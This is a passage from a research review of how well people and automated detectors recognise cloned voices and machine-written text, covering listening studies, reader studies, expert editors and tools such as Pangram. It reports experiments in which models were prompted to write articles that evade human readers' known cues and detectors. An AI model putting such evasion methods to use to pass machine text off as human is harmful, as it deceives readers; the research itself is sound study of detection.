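| San Segundo and colleagues | Commercial clones, best of several | 52% | 66% | 0.46 | +0.18 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Commercial clones, cleaned | 42% | 62% | 0.10 | +0.25 |

The studies that used only clones from a commercial service have the lowest d′, and the more carefully the researchers prepared the clones, the lower it is. Listeners in these studies also leaned towards answering "genuine", whereas those in Mai's and in Müller and Choong's experiments leaned slightly towards "fake". Müller and Choong's players knew they were playing a game about spotting fakes, and saw the right answer each time. Differences between the groups of listeners may also affect the results, so the ranking of the studies by d′ is only suggestive.

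San Segundo and colleagues found that the advantage of hearing one's native language depended on the type of clip. Japanese listeners recognised only 37% of the synthetic Spanish audiobooks, compared with 65% of the Japanese ones. Across the Spanish clips, their judgments were almost unrelated to whether the voice was real (d′ close to zero). Spanish listeners did best on interviews in Spanish, correctly identifying 78% of the genuine clips and 71% of the clones, but did poorly on Spanish audiobooks. These finer differences are uncertain because each group was small and individual scores varied widely.

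Mai and colleagues found no difference in detection between English and Mandarin, but each of their participants was fluent in the language of the clips. The study shows that neither language is easier to fake, but it did not test whether knowing the language helps. A person who gets a call in a second language may be at a greater disadvantage than the English-language studies suggest. However, when Malinka and colleagues tested Czech and Slovak participants with pairs of clips in both languages, which are closely related, the Czech participants scored about 92% in each language and the Slovak participants about 84%. The gap therefore reflects some difference between the groups other than their knowledge of the languages.

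Speaking style also affected detection. San Segundo and colleagues expected cloned interviews to be easier to detect than cloned audiobooks, because spontaneous speech contains hesitations and unfinished words that are hard to imitate. This was true for Spanish listeners judging Spanish, but Japanese listeners judging Japanese correctly identified 80% of the genuine interviews and only 49% of the cloned ones. For audiobooks, they correctly identified about 65% of both. Their sensitivity (d′) was almost the same for interviews (0.83) as for audiobooks (0.77), but their response bias (c) was about 0 for audiobooks and +0.44 for interviews, so the conversational style made them more inclined to judge any voice genuine.

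Because the interviews featured celebrities, the team could also test whether knowing a voice helps. It made no significant difference among Japanese listeners. San Segundo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with conflicting results. In 2015, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found accuracy of around 50% whether or not people knew the voice. In 2021, Wenger and colleagues, using a newer cloning system, found that accuracy rose to about 80% for famous speakers, although briefly hearing an unfamiliar speaker first did not help. These experiments tested only whether people know how a celebrity sounds on television, which differs from knowing how a relative sounds on the telephone.

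Listeners have more to go on when they judge political speeches, since most know the speaker and may know what he or she is likely to say. Groh and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 participants on real and fabricated speeches. Participants told real speeches from fabricated ones more accurately with sound or video than from a transcript alone. Deepfakes were harder to recognise when a text-to-speech system supplied the voice than when an actor did.

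### Settings closer to everyday life

Malinka and colleagues tested 31 people who did not know that a WhatsApp conversation would include a fake voice message, and none of them reacted to the fake during the conversation. One participant asked to hear the message again, but then answered the quiz question like everyone else. Afterwards, 13 people said that the recording quality had been worse, and one mentioned having recognised a sign of a deepfake. About a third of the participants explained that they had not thought of a fake because they were concentrating on the facts and expected voice messages to sound a bit rough.

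The researchers then told participants that one of the five messages was synthetic and asked which. 84% picked only the right one, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The background noise that the team had added can't have hidden much, since people found the fake easily once they were looking for it. A panel of 12 people who regularly work with deepfakes had rated the fake a mediocre three out of five. Four in five participants were 23 or younger, 42% worked in computing and 84% had heard of deepfakes, so ignorance of the technology does not explain why they missed the fake at first. Finding it after the revelation was still easier than it would be on a real call, because participants could compare it with four genuine messages from the same narrator.

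In the same team's announced test, people using headphones picked the fake from a pair 92% of the time, compared with 81% for people using loudspeakers. Participants chose their own equipment, so the headphone users may have been more careful listeners.

Bhatti and colleagues embedded synthetic voices in scam calls and report that their 22 participants were 37.5% accurate, which they conclude is "reliably worse than random guessing". This is inconsistent with the d′ of about zero that they also report. If half the clips are synthetic and people choose only between "AI" and "human", a d′ of zero always gives 50% accuracy, whatever their bias. Someone who calls everything human, for instance, is right on every genuine clip and wrong on every fake.

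Most of the discrepancy arises because the researchers counted "unsure" answers as errors. The percentages they report for each clip imply that between 11% and 21% of all answers were "unsure". People who gave that many "unsure" answers and guessed the rest would score between 40% and 44%. When participants gave a definite answer, they were right between 42% and 47% of the time. That is close to guessing and possibly a little worse, which fits a d′ of about zero or slightly below.

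People could still do worse than chance on these clips if a misleading cue happened to be more common in the fakes. When a calm synthetic voice read the banking scam, 73% of participants thought the caller was human. When a human read the same script in an urgent tone, 68% thought it was AI. Confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy, since about half of the participants were "very confident" in their answers to several clips that most of them got wrong.

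Erscoi and Kinnunen asked people to mark the synthetic parts of a clip, and describe their detection of fully synthetic speech as below chance. Listeners marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic material, and the group's verdict on every fully synthetic clip was "partly synthetic". A clip counted as genuine only if it had no marks. Listeners noticed something odd in every fully synthetic clip but underestimated how much of it was fake.

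Listeners' marks for suspicious speech covered 3.6% of genuine clips and were more than twice as dense on fully synthetic ones. This is weak discrimination, but it leaves some room for using people's suspicions. Flagging a single suspicious word is what most people would do on the telephone, where one such moment should be enough to make them hang up.

The listeners marked 29% of the synthetic stretches spliced into genuine speech as fake, far more than in fully synthetic clips. They could probably compare these stretches with the real voice around them, and they may also have heard the joins. They wrongly marked 11% of the genuine speech in the spliced clips, three times the rate in fully genuine ones, so the fake parts made them suspect the real parts too.

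Listeners also rated how mechanical, expressive and clear each clip sounded. They gave genuine clips the best ratings, spliced clips the next best and fully synthetic clips the worst, although nobody had told them which were which. The difference between genuine and fully synthetic clips was large, about one and a half standard deviations. People may therefore notice that a voice sounds slightly odd without concluding that it is fake. Erscoi and Kinnunen warn that a victim who feels uneasy may still do what the caller wants.

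The experiment also tested whether the setting affects detection. Some participants read that they were evaluating a promising new technology, and others read that a malicious organisation was targeting the platform. On a random half of trials, the clip was labelled as coming from a verified source. Neither the scenario nor the label had a reliable effect of its own on accuracy. All participants knew that some clips were fake, so the setting may have done little to make them more suspicious.

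### What listeners listen for

Listeners mostly rely on the melody and timing of speech to judge whether a voice is synthetic. San Segundo and colleagues collected 1,760 written explanations of such judgements. Spanish listeners mentioned intonation most often, followed by pauses, speed and emotion. Japanese listeners also mentioned intonation, along with fluency, breathing and rhythm. Both groups associated laughter, hesitation and audible breath with a real person, and a flat or monotonous delivery with a machine. In Mai's study, English speakers mentioned breathing more often than Mandarin speakers, who paid more attention to cadence and the spacing of words.

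Pauses and hesitations help listeners tell human from synthetic speech only if they occur more often in one than in the other. They used to be more common in human speech because older systems read every sentence without stumbling. Bhatti and colleagues removed that difference by scripting the same hesitations for both kinds of voice, so hearing "um" in a clip did not help listeners tell whether the voice was human. Yet more than a third of the 315 reasons the researchers coded concerned interruptions such as filler words, hesitations, stuttering and breaths, which people treated as signs of a human.

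Listeners who expect real people to stumble may also doubt genuine speakers. Participants called some human recordings AI because they were monotonous or "too flawless". A receptionist reading a standard greeting, a newsreader or a nervous witness reciting a prepared statement may have few hesitations and little expression, so these listeners will doubt them first. Scammers can easily add hesitations to a synthetic voice's script.

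Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study most often mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise as cues. The worst fifth of listeners relied on breathing as much as on inflection, while the best fifth relied mainly on inflection and mentioned the pace of speech more often. The level of background noise in a clip had no significant effect on accuracy. Warren and colleagues, in a 2024 study cited by Müller and Choong, found that preconceptions about accents and noise mislead listeners. That could lead people to doubt genuine callers who have an unfamiliar accent or a bad line.

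All 300 listeners in Barrington's test correctly identified six recordings, all of them genuine. Five of the six were unscripted, with mouth clicks, background sounds and several hesitations. Any one of these details is easy to add to a fake, but they are still useful when many occur naturally. In a small follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined reading aloud with a spontaneous answer. The team therefore suggests keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. However, the follow-up had only 25 clips, could not separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length, and did not have listeners speak with a caller.

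Details of pronunciation may be more reliable than melody, although few people listen for them. Sun and colleagues describe research that trained people to notice features such as the small burst of air at the start or end of a word, as well as pitch, pauses, breath and sound quality. In San Segundo's study, listeners mentioned particular consonants only 13 times in 1,760 explanations, but were right 11 of those times. One recognised a clone of a Spanish celebrity because it overemphasised the "s" sounds that she normally pronounces weakly. All 13 comments came from five people in the Spanish group, where 39% of participants had studied linguistics. These five may have been right because consonants are a good clue, or because people who notice consonants are better listeners.

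## How well readers recognise machine-written text

A reader who suspects that a machine wrote something can judge only by its wording and content, without the breath, pitch or timing of a voice. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested how well people can recognise machine-written text from these clues. In six experiments, 4,600 people read short introductions of Airbnb hosts, OkCupid dating profiles, and profiles from Guru, a site where companies find freelancers. In the three main experiments, half of the profiles came from real users and half from GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models that the researchers had trained further on thousands of real profiles from the same sites.

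Participants in the main experiments were right between 50% and 52% of the time. Neither a bonus for good scores nor feedback after each answer made a difference, and people who took longer did no better. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written", and the researchers counted "not sure" as suspicion. By this measure, people called 53.8% of the profiles human. With an accuracy of 51.7%, this implies a hit rate of about 48% and a false alarm rate of about 44.5%, or a d′ of roughly 0.09.

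The models were crude by today's standards and made visible mistakes. One generated host profile praised the snow in Vermont "that we get to ski during the summer". The researchers asked 1,300 other people to mark profiles that were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. These readers marked generated profiles more often, calling 12.7% of them repetitive, for example, against 7.1% of the real ones. A rule that labelled a profile as AI-written if at least one reader found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. Part of that gain probably came from pooling the opinions of two or three readers per profile, but the result still shows that the text held clues people missed when asked directly about AI.

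### Shared rules of thumb

Participants' answers agreed only weakly, but more often than guesses would. The researchers therefore looked for the rules people were using by comparing the features that made readers suspect AI with the features AI profiles actually had. The table gives the change in the odds associated with each feature, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers suspected AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
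|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Grammatical errors | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions, such as "I'm" | −5% | +13% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | no clear link |
| Words about family | −9% | no clear link |

Repetition and nonsense were good clues, but readers gave them too little weight. Readers also treated clumsy grammar and unusual vocabulary as signs of a machine, although both were more common in profiles written by people. They took mentions of a wife, a son or a childhood home as signs of a human writer, but the models wrote about families just as often.

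Because participants shared these mistakes, the researchers could predict them. They trained software on participants' answers, and it correctly predicted whether people would take a new profile for human about 58% of the time. They then generated a large number of profiles, kept the 20% that the software rated most human, and showed a sample to new participants. People judged 65.7% of these selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of profiles written by people and 51.6% of ordinary generated ones. For selected freelancer profiles, the figure was 71%.

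In Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), Hancock says the real concern is AI text that seems "more human than human". The comparison between machine-written and real profiles was uneven, however, because the researchers chose the machine profiles that seemed most human but picked the real ones at random. Choosing the real profiles the same way would presumably raise their score too. But a scammer can generate a thousand profiles and post only the best, while an honest host has no reason to. The researchers also needed no model better than GPT-2 or GPT-3, only knowledge of what readers look for.

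### About 59% across ten genres

In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) had 214 participants judge 500 texts from ten genres, half written by people and half by language models. After discarding careless answers, the researchers had 7,943 judgments, about 37 per person. Participants were right about 59% of the time (d′ ≈ 0.46) and leaned slightly towards answering "human".

Accuracy depended on the genre and on which model had produced the text. People found machine-written text easier to identify in structured and factual formats than in more complex kinds of writing. Readers who chose "AI-generated" tended to cite monotony or a lack of coherence, but giving such reasons had very little effect on their accuracy. Practice within the test improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2%. Age made no difference, though other personal characteristics did.

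Two automated detectors reached 88% accuracy on the same texts. Both scores are less useful when few texts are machine-written. Suppose that ten essays in a pile of 100 come from a machine, and that readers and detectors make mistakes on both kinds of essay equally often. A reader who is right 59% of the time will flag about 43 essays, of which six are machine-written. A detector that is right 88% of the time will flag about 20, of which nine are machine-written. A teacher who relied on her own judgment would accuse about six honest students for every dishonest one, and one who relied on the detector would still accuse slightly more honest students than dishonest ones.

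### A news study with inconsistent counts

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that readers could not tell machine-written news from human-written news. Visitors to their website read short pieces of news, some from human sources and most from six language models, and rated each on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of human and machine text did not differ significantly. Each model averaged between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

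The numbers published by Loth and colleagues contradict one another. They report 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, or 2.2 each, but also that everyone judged at least five items and that the median was 12, which would require at least about 9,000 judgments. Their statistical test comparing the six models implies 2,355 judgments of machine-written text alone, more than the reported total for all text. They also describe a correlation of −0.10 between accuracy and political extremity as not significant (p = 0.12), which fits a sample of about 240 people but would be clearly significant among 1,054.

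*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier paper about the same website, analysed 918 judgments from 154 people. Its correlations for political extremity and for familiarity with fake news match the later paper's to two decimal places, which is unlikely if the sample really grew sevenfold in between. Yet the two papers differ on the models. In the earlier one, readers mistook GPT-4's text for human writing far more readily than any other model's, whereas in the later one no model stood out.

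The design would be a weak test of detection even if the counts were right. About 98% of the items were machine-written, so only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments can have concerned human writing. Loth and colleagues report a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between the ratings of the two kinds of text, but their test result gives that figure only if the two groups are equally large. With about 46 judgments of human writing and 2,270 of machine writing, the same result means a difference of about 0.13, plus or minus about 0.3. A difference of about 0.4, close to what TURING's participants achieved, is therefore still possible. The study does not show whether readers can tell who wrote the news.

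### What Ramos's review can establish

In the review with the widest coverage, Ramos concluded that people generally do not beat chance reliably. Ramos took 34 estimates of accuracy from 30 studies and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each, the range of true accuracies that fit the result. Eight intervals lay entirely above 50% and one entirely below. Text accounted for 24 of the 34 estimates but only two of the eight intervals above 50%. One of those two came from 576 Hungarian speakers, who correctly judged 66% of the narrative texts they read, and the other from a small experiment on conversations with a chatbot.

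The way he calculated the intervals makes success hard to demonstrate. He used the number of raters as the sample size, as if each person had judged a single text. By that method, a result counts as above chance only if

accuracy > 50% + 98% / √n

where n is the number of raters. Eight raters have to be right at least 85% of the time, and 20 raters 72%. Two raters cannot pass even with perfect scores. The review includes two people who were 97% and 99% accurate in identifying machine-written personal statements, and two poetry critics who both recognised a machine's poem, and neither result counts as better than chance. Twelve of the 21 studies of text had fewer than 25 raters.

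In a study of phishing, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money, 21 security professionals gave about 254 answers, of which 145 (57%) were right. If each professional counts as one observation, the confidence interval runs from 37% to 75%. If each answer counts, it runs from 51% to 63%, which just excludes the 50% expected from guessing. Counting answers makes the interval too narrow, because answers by the same person resemble one another, but counting people discards most of the data. A proper analysis would model differences between raters and between texts. That requires the individual answers, and most of the studies published only totals.

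An interval that contains 50% also contains better scores, so it cannot show that people are guessing. In another study, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written excerpts in the style of German theses and 64% of human-written ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.53, slightly above TURING's, but the result fails Ramos's test, which requires a group of this size to score 62%.

Ramos reports that accuracy averaged 58%, weighted by the number of raters, in the seven studies of personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts. By his method, the 178 raters in those studies needed 57.3% to beat chance, so the combined result narrowly does. Combining such different studies is crude, but the result is close to the 59% in TURING.

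Several larger studies, in which people were right about half the time, better support the review's conclusion. Sixty student teachers correctly judged 49.9% of essays that imitated a 17-year-old's writing, and 151 consumers correctly judged 53.2% of restaurant reviews. An average can hide differences between people, though. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 68 translators one human-written and two machine-written Italian stories. The average ratings were inconclusive, but 11 people clearly sorted the stories correctly and nine got them exactly backwards.

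The only result that looks much worse than chance is the 28% accuracy that Ramos lists for 20 language instructors judging translations from English into Arabic. That figure is only their hit rate on machine translations, and without a false alarm rate it does not show how well they could tell machine translations from human ones.

Ramos's selection of studies is also limited. He searched one database, which returned 22,541 records in order of relevance, and stopped after 1,200 because the last 100 had contained nothing suitable. His 30 studies include neither the frequent users of language models whom Russell and colleagues tested nor the Czech readers whom Milička and colleagues trained. Those two studies provide some of the strongest evidence that some readers can do far better than average. For untrained readers, the evidence suggests that they usually score a few points above chance,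 which is too little to justify acting on a single judgment.

### Genre and model

Other sources report accuracy on particular kinds of writing. *Text editions* (Bot or Not?) reports on a public quiz from Lancaster University in which people judge 15 positive hotel reviews. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could spot AI answers to open questions in online questionnaires. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier results, including those of a 2024 experiment by Chein and colleagues on news and social media comments. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a poetry experiment in which readers also rated the machine's poems higher than human ones for rhythm and beauty.

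| Kind of text | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | 46.6% | *Is This Book AI-Generated?* |
| School essays | 49.9% | Ramos |
| Personal profiles | 50–52% | Jakesch and colleagues |
| Restaurant reviews | 53.2% | Ramos |
| News | 57% | Wang and colleagues |
| Ten genres together | 59% | Kalashnikova and colleagues |
| Hotel reviews | 64.8% | Bot or Not? |
| Stories in Hungarian | 66% | Ramos |
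| Questionnaire answers | 76% | Lebrun and colleagues |
| Social media comments | 78% | Wang and colleagues |

Most of these rows differ in their readers and models as well as in genre. The exception is Chein's experiment, in which the same 203 people judged news and comments, both from GPT-3.5, and scored 21 points higher on the comments. News has a uniform house style that a model can copy easily, while online comments are full of slang, anger and in-jokes, which a polite chatbot may not produce unless asked.

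In February 2026, the average score on the hotel-review quiz was 60.7% across 589 results. By 20 July, it had risen to 64.8% across 7,066 results, so the newcomers averaged about 65%. Most of them arrived after the *Guardian* published an article about AI and language that opened with a miniature version of the quiz. The rise may therefore reflect the newcomers' particular interest in language rather than an improvement in the public's ability to spot machine-written text.

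Wang and colleagues tested 19 native speakers of nine languages, all experienced with language models, and found that a single reader's accuracy can vary by genre. One Vietnamese reader picked the human text in 80% of news pairs but only 51% of Wikipedia pairs, no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because it is so prominent in their training text. However, two Kazakh readers scored about 80% on Wikipedia, and factual formats were the easier ones in TURING. "Factual" is probably too broad a category to predict how well a reader will do.

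A more capable model does not always fool people more often, either. An Italian reader in the same study recognised news from GPT-4o every time and news from the largest Llama 3 model 99.7% of the time, but recognised only 88% of the news from Anita, a much smaller model that its developers had adapted to Italian. On Arabic tweets, however, GPT-4o was harder to recognise than the smaller Qwen2. In the Levantine dialect, the reader took 85% of GPT-4o's tweets for human, compared with 69% of those by real people. These are one reader's judgments on 75 tweets of each kind, but they show machine-written text passing for human more often than human text does, a pattern that Jakesch and colleagues had to produce by selecting texts.

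### Language and length

The effect of language on detection is hard to separate from other differences between studies. Wang and colleagues' readers recognised machine-written text better in Chinese, English, Arabic, Italian and Russian than in Vietnamese, Kazakh, Hindi and Japanese. But most languages had only one or two readers, and the texts came from different genres, so the ranking may have little to do with language.

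There is better evidence that each language offers its own clues. Farrell's translators noticed English habits in ChatGPT's Italian. For instance, it kept putting "his" or "her" before parts of the body, though Italian usually leaves these words out when the owner is obvious. Readers of English have no equivalent sign, since the model's habits are already English. Readers in Wang and colleagues' study also found that machine-written text lacked local, cultural and religious detail in several languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

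A longer text should be easier to judge. If every sentence held a small, independent clue and the reader combined them perfectly, d′ would grow with the square root of the number of sentences. A text four times as long would then double d′, raising a score of 59% to about 68%. Wang and colleagues attribute their Arabic reader's score of 50% on tweets partly to the tweets' shortness.

Readers do not seem to collect clues this efficiently, though. Jakesch and colleagues found no effect of length, but their profiles ran only from 30 to 90 words, which left little room for one. In a more telling case from Ramos's review, 20 experienced surgeons read complete research manuscripts of about 2,500 words and identified the author correctly only 54% of the time. A long text helps if it contains faults the reader can recognise, such as contradictions in a story, which Farrell's translators found to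 be among the most reliable signs. Scientific papers follow such a fixed form that extra pages may add few clues about who wrote them.

### Pairs of texts

As with voices, people score higher on pairs of texts than on single ones. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants saw ten pairs of passages on moral questions, one by a person and one by a chatbot, and tried to identify the chatbot's. About 80% were right more than half the time, compared with the 38% expected from random guessing. This is consistent with each person having about a 67% chance of getting any one pair right, which corresponds to only about 63% on single texts.

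Wang and colleagues' readers averaged 87.6%, and most of them saw a human text beside a machine's version. The same conversion turns that score on pairs into about 79% on single texts. This is still well above most of the averages in the table of genres, probably because the readers were experienced. The paired result should apply to a teacher who can compare an essay with a chatbot's response to the same assignment, but it is less informative about someone reading a single review or email.

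### Forewarning and conversation

Participants in nearly all of these studies knew that a machine might have written what they were reading. Kober and colleagues varied this in an experiment, included by Ramos, in which 21 women held conversations with either an AI or a human experimenter. Those warned beforehand that the partner might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those not warned. With only 21 people, the intervals around these figures are wide, about 65% to 95% and 32% to 71%, and they overlap. The direction of the difference fits Levine's theory that people do not consider deception until something prompts them to.

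A warning alone is not enough, because Jakesch and colleagues' participants had one and still scored no better than chance. Conversation probably made the difference, since a person who suspects a chatbot can ask it something and see whether the reply makes sense. The Lancaster team is testing this with an imaginary dating app. Bot or Not?'s *Turing text editions* describes a pilot in which each side asks and answers three questions, and a moderator passes the messages along so that the speed of the replies doesn't reveal which partners are AI. By July 2026, 17 of 18 people with an AI partner had identified it. One said that the partner used full stops and did not pick up on the participant's tone.

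These 18 conversations give a hit rate but no false alarm rate, because the team had not finished the conversations between two people. It is therefore unclear whether readers could recognise machine-written text or were just suspicious in general.

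## Whether experience and professional skill improve detection

People might get better at detection by handling a lot of machine output, or through a profession that trains them to read or listen closely. These effects are hard to separate because many people have both kinds of experience, such as a freelance editor who corrects a chatbot's drafts every day. But a lecturer who has marked essays for thirty years may have little experience of chatbots, and an accountant who uses one for spreadsheets may have no training in judging prose. Researchers know much more about readers than about listeners, and Russell and colleagues ran the most detailed test of experienced readers.

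### Five readers and 300 articles

Russell and colleagues hired readers on Upwork, a freelancing website, and gave them articles in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these articles, a language model wrote a counterpart of similar length from the same title and subtitle. Readers saw the articles in random order and without titles, so they could not easily match the pairs. They labelled each article as human or machine, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision.

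GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first batch. Four readers who did not use language models for writing correctly identified 56.7% of these articles and mistook 51.7% of the human articles for machine ones, for a d′ of about 0.13. Five readers who often used language models for writing or editing identified 92.7% and mistook only 3% or 4% of the human articles, for a d′ of more than 3. The two groups were almost equally confident, with average ratings of 4.0 for the first and 4.4 for the second.

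Only the five experienced readers judged the other four batches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the machine articles in one batch, and GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence for another. The last two used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. Before the final batch, the researchers paid the readers $45 each to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guide, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader using the guide.

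The table shows the percentage of machine-written articles that each reader caught and, in brackets, the percentage of human articles wrongly flagged. Each article accounts for 3.3 percentage points within a batch. The last two rows show commercial detection programs.

| | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to evade | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) | 97 (7) |
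| Reader 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) | 88 (12) |
| Reader 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) | 59 (2) |
| Reader 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (6) |
| Reader 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (1) |
| Majority vote | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) | 99 (0) |
| Pangram | 100 (0) | 100 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (10) | 99 (3) |
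| GPTZero | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) | 77 (0) | 47 (3) | 85 (1) |

The one article that the majority got wrong came from o1-pro. Voting explains much of the group's success. Individual readers were wrong about 9% of the time on average, but if five such readers made unrelated mistakes, the majority would be wrong about 0.7% of the time, or roughly two articles in 300.

A teacher or editor usually has one reader available, not five. If a machine wrote ten of the essays in a pile of 100, one reader with this group's average scores would catch about nine of them and wrongly accuse about five honest students. That is far better than the average reader in *TURING*, who would make six wrong accusations for every right one, but the error rate is still too high to punish anyone on one reader's word. When the five readers voted, they accused none of the 150 human writers, although with so few articles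 the true rate of wrong accusations could be as high as 2%.

### Why experienced readers' cues worked

Experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They knew words that the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed that the models kept listing things in threes. They also became suspicious when everyone quoted in an article spoke in the same style as the article. One pointed out that human journalists repeat "says", while models vary it with "notes" and "explains".

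The four inexperienced readers also paid attention to vocabulary, but took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI. They expected people to write more grammatically than models, though people make more mistakes. They also treated a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to flag many genuine articles, since professional reporting is usually neutral. The readers of online profiles whom Jakesch and colleagues tested made similar mistakes about grammar and rare words. Inexperienced readers judge by their assumptions about how AI writes, rather than by their memory of actual AI text, as experienced readers do.

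Individual cues were unreliable. Only one reader noticed that the models often named invented people Emily or Sarah, although one of these names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The cue stopped working with o1-pro, which more often used the names of real people. When the researchers prompted o1-pro to avoid the listed clues, readers relied less on vocabulary, but four of them still caught at least 87% of the articles. They noticed, for example, that the model used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." more often than journalists do.

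Reader 3, though experienced, was misled by o1-pro's frequent use of contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", which this reader took as signs of a human writer. Listeners make the same mistake when they treat "um" as proof that a voice is human. Reader 3 still flagged almost no human articles, so checking only for false accusations would not have revealed the problem. In the final batch, Reader 1 made the opposite error and flagged seven of the 30 human articles as AI-generated.

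Cues that help people detect AI-written text sometimes lead them to flag human writing. Vocabulary came up in 31% of the explanations for wrongly flagged articles, usually because a human journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

### How far the result reaches

Results from the first batch overstate the five readers' skill, because the researchers used those results to choose the readers. To find more people like the top scorer in their pilot study, the researchers recruited ten native English speakers who worked as editors or writers, often used language models and had edited the models' output. Each candidate first judged five articles that most of the pilot readers had got wrong. Five passed, and four of them then judged at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly.

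The later batches are a fairer test because the researchers no longer dropped anyone. In those batches, the five caught 86% of machine-written articles on average and wrongly flagged 6% of human ones. Four of the ten experienced editors considered during recruitment had this skill, but with so few candidates the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Frequent use alone does not guarantee skill. An earlier study of six frequent users, cited by Wang and colleagues, found accuracies from 41% to 94% on Reddit posts and abstracts of scientific papers.

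All five successful readers combined frequent use of language models with work as editors, proofreaders, writers or language teachers. Neither was enough on its own, since the four inexperienced readers included a professional writer, an author who also tutored English and wrote advertising copy, and someone in finance who used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama every day. The pattern comes from only nine readers, so it doesn't prove that both are needed.

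The skill of detecting AI text carried over from one model to another. Three readers who had never used Claude still caught at least 97% of its articles. Reader 2, who had not used it either, relied more on a list of overused words. That reader caught 80% and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. Knowing which words one model overuses may help less with a new model than a general sense of how machine prose is put together.

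All 300 articles were American non-fiction of fewer than 1,000 words, and the models dated from 2024. Editors had polished the human articles, which may make them easier or harder to recognise than a student's essay. Models wrote the machine articles from start to finish, so the study does not show whether the readers could recognise a person's draft that a chatbot had only tidied up.

### Language researchers in nine languages

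Wang and colleagues' 19 readers, who averaged 87.6%, were researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, rather than professional writers. Six were final-year undergraduates with one or two years' experience of research on detecting machine text, and the rest were master's or doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Five of them judged the same Chinese questions and answers and scored between 99% and 100%. Wang and colleagues had not selected their readers for their ability to detect machine text, so these results are better evidence than Russell and colleagues' about the effect of exposure alone.

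Much of that success came from easy clues. Most readers saw a human and a machine text side by side, and some machine texts still had bullet points and the asterisks that chatbots use for bold type. The human texts were often plain blocks, partly because of how they were collected and converted. This clue disappears if someone removes the formatting before handing in an essay.

The team then asked the readers to help write better instructions for the models, such as to include specific details, vary the structure and avoid bullet points. When the same readers judged the new texts, their average fell to 72.5%, even though they had more practice by then and knew what had changed. If they judged all the texts in pairs, this would correspond to about 66% on single texts, only seven points above the general readers in TURING.

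This is a bigger drop than most of Russell and colleagues' readers showed on o1-pro text written to evade detection. The two tests used different models, instructions and languages, but the choice of readers probably matters too. Russell and colleagues kept only the best candidates, and one of their five still failed completely. People with plenty of exposure but no such screening may find it much harder to detect text from a model told to write like a person.

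### Automated detectors and the models of 2026

The best automated detector in 2025, Pangram, caught the same share of machine-written articles as five experienced readers voting together, although it wrongly flagged a few human ones. It was more accurate than any of the five readers alone. The other detectors were much weaker. Binoculars, which is freely available, caught only 7% of the articles that o1-pro wrote to evade detection.

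Language models themselves were poor detectors at that time. GPT-4o, with a simple instruction to say whether a person or a machine had written an article, caught 71% of the machine articles but only 7% of the evasive ones. Progress since then has been fast. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave a similar instruction to recent models. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of wholly machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1. It also wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts in English, while Pangram flagged none. (One member of the team works for Pangram Labs.)

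These results weaken the case for hiring people. Russell and colleagues valued experienced readers partly because they could explain their verdicts, but the newer models can do this too. The five readers also cost far more, about 14 dollars per article in total, whereas Desai and colleagues put the price of checking a document at about 38 cents with Pangram and less than three cents with GPT-6.1 Sol.

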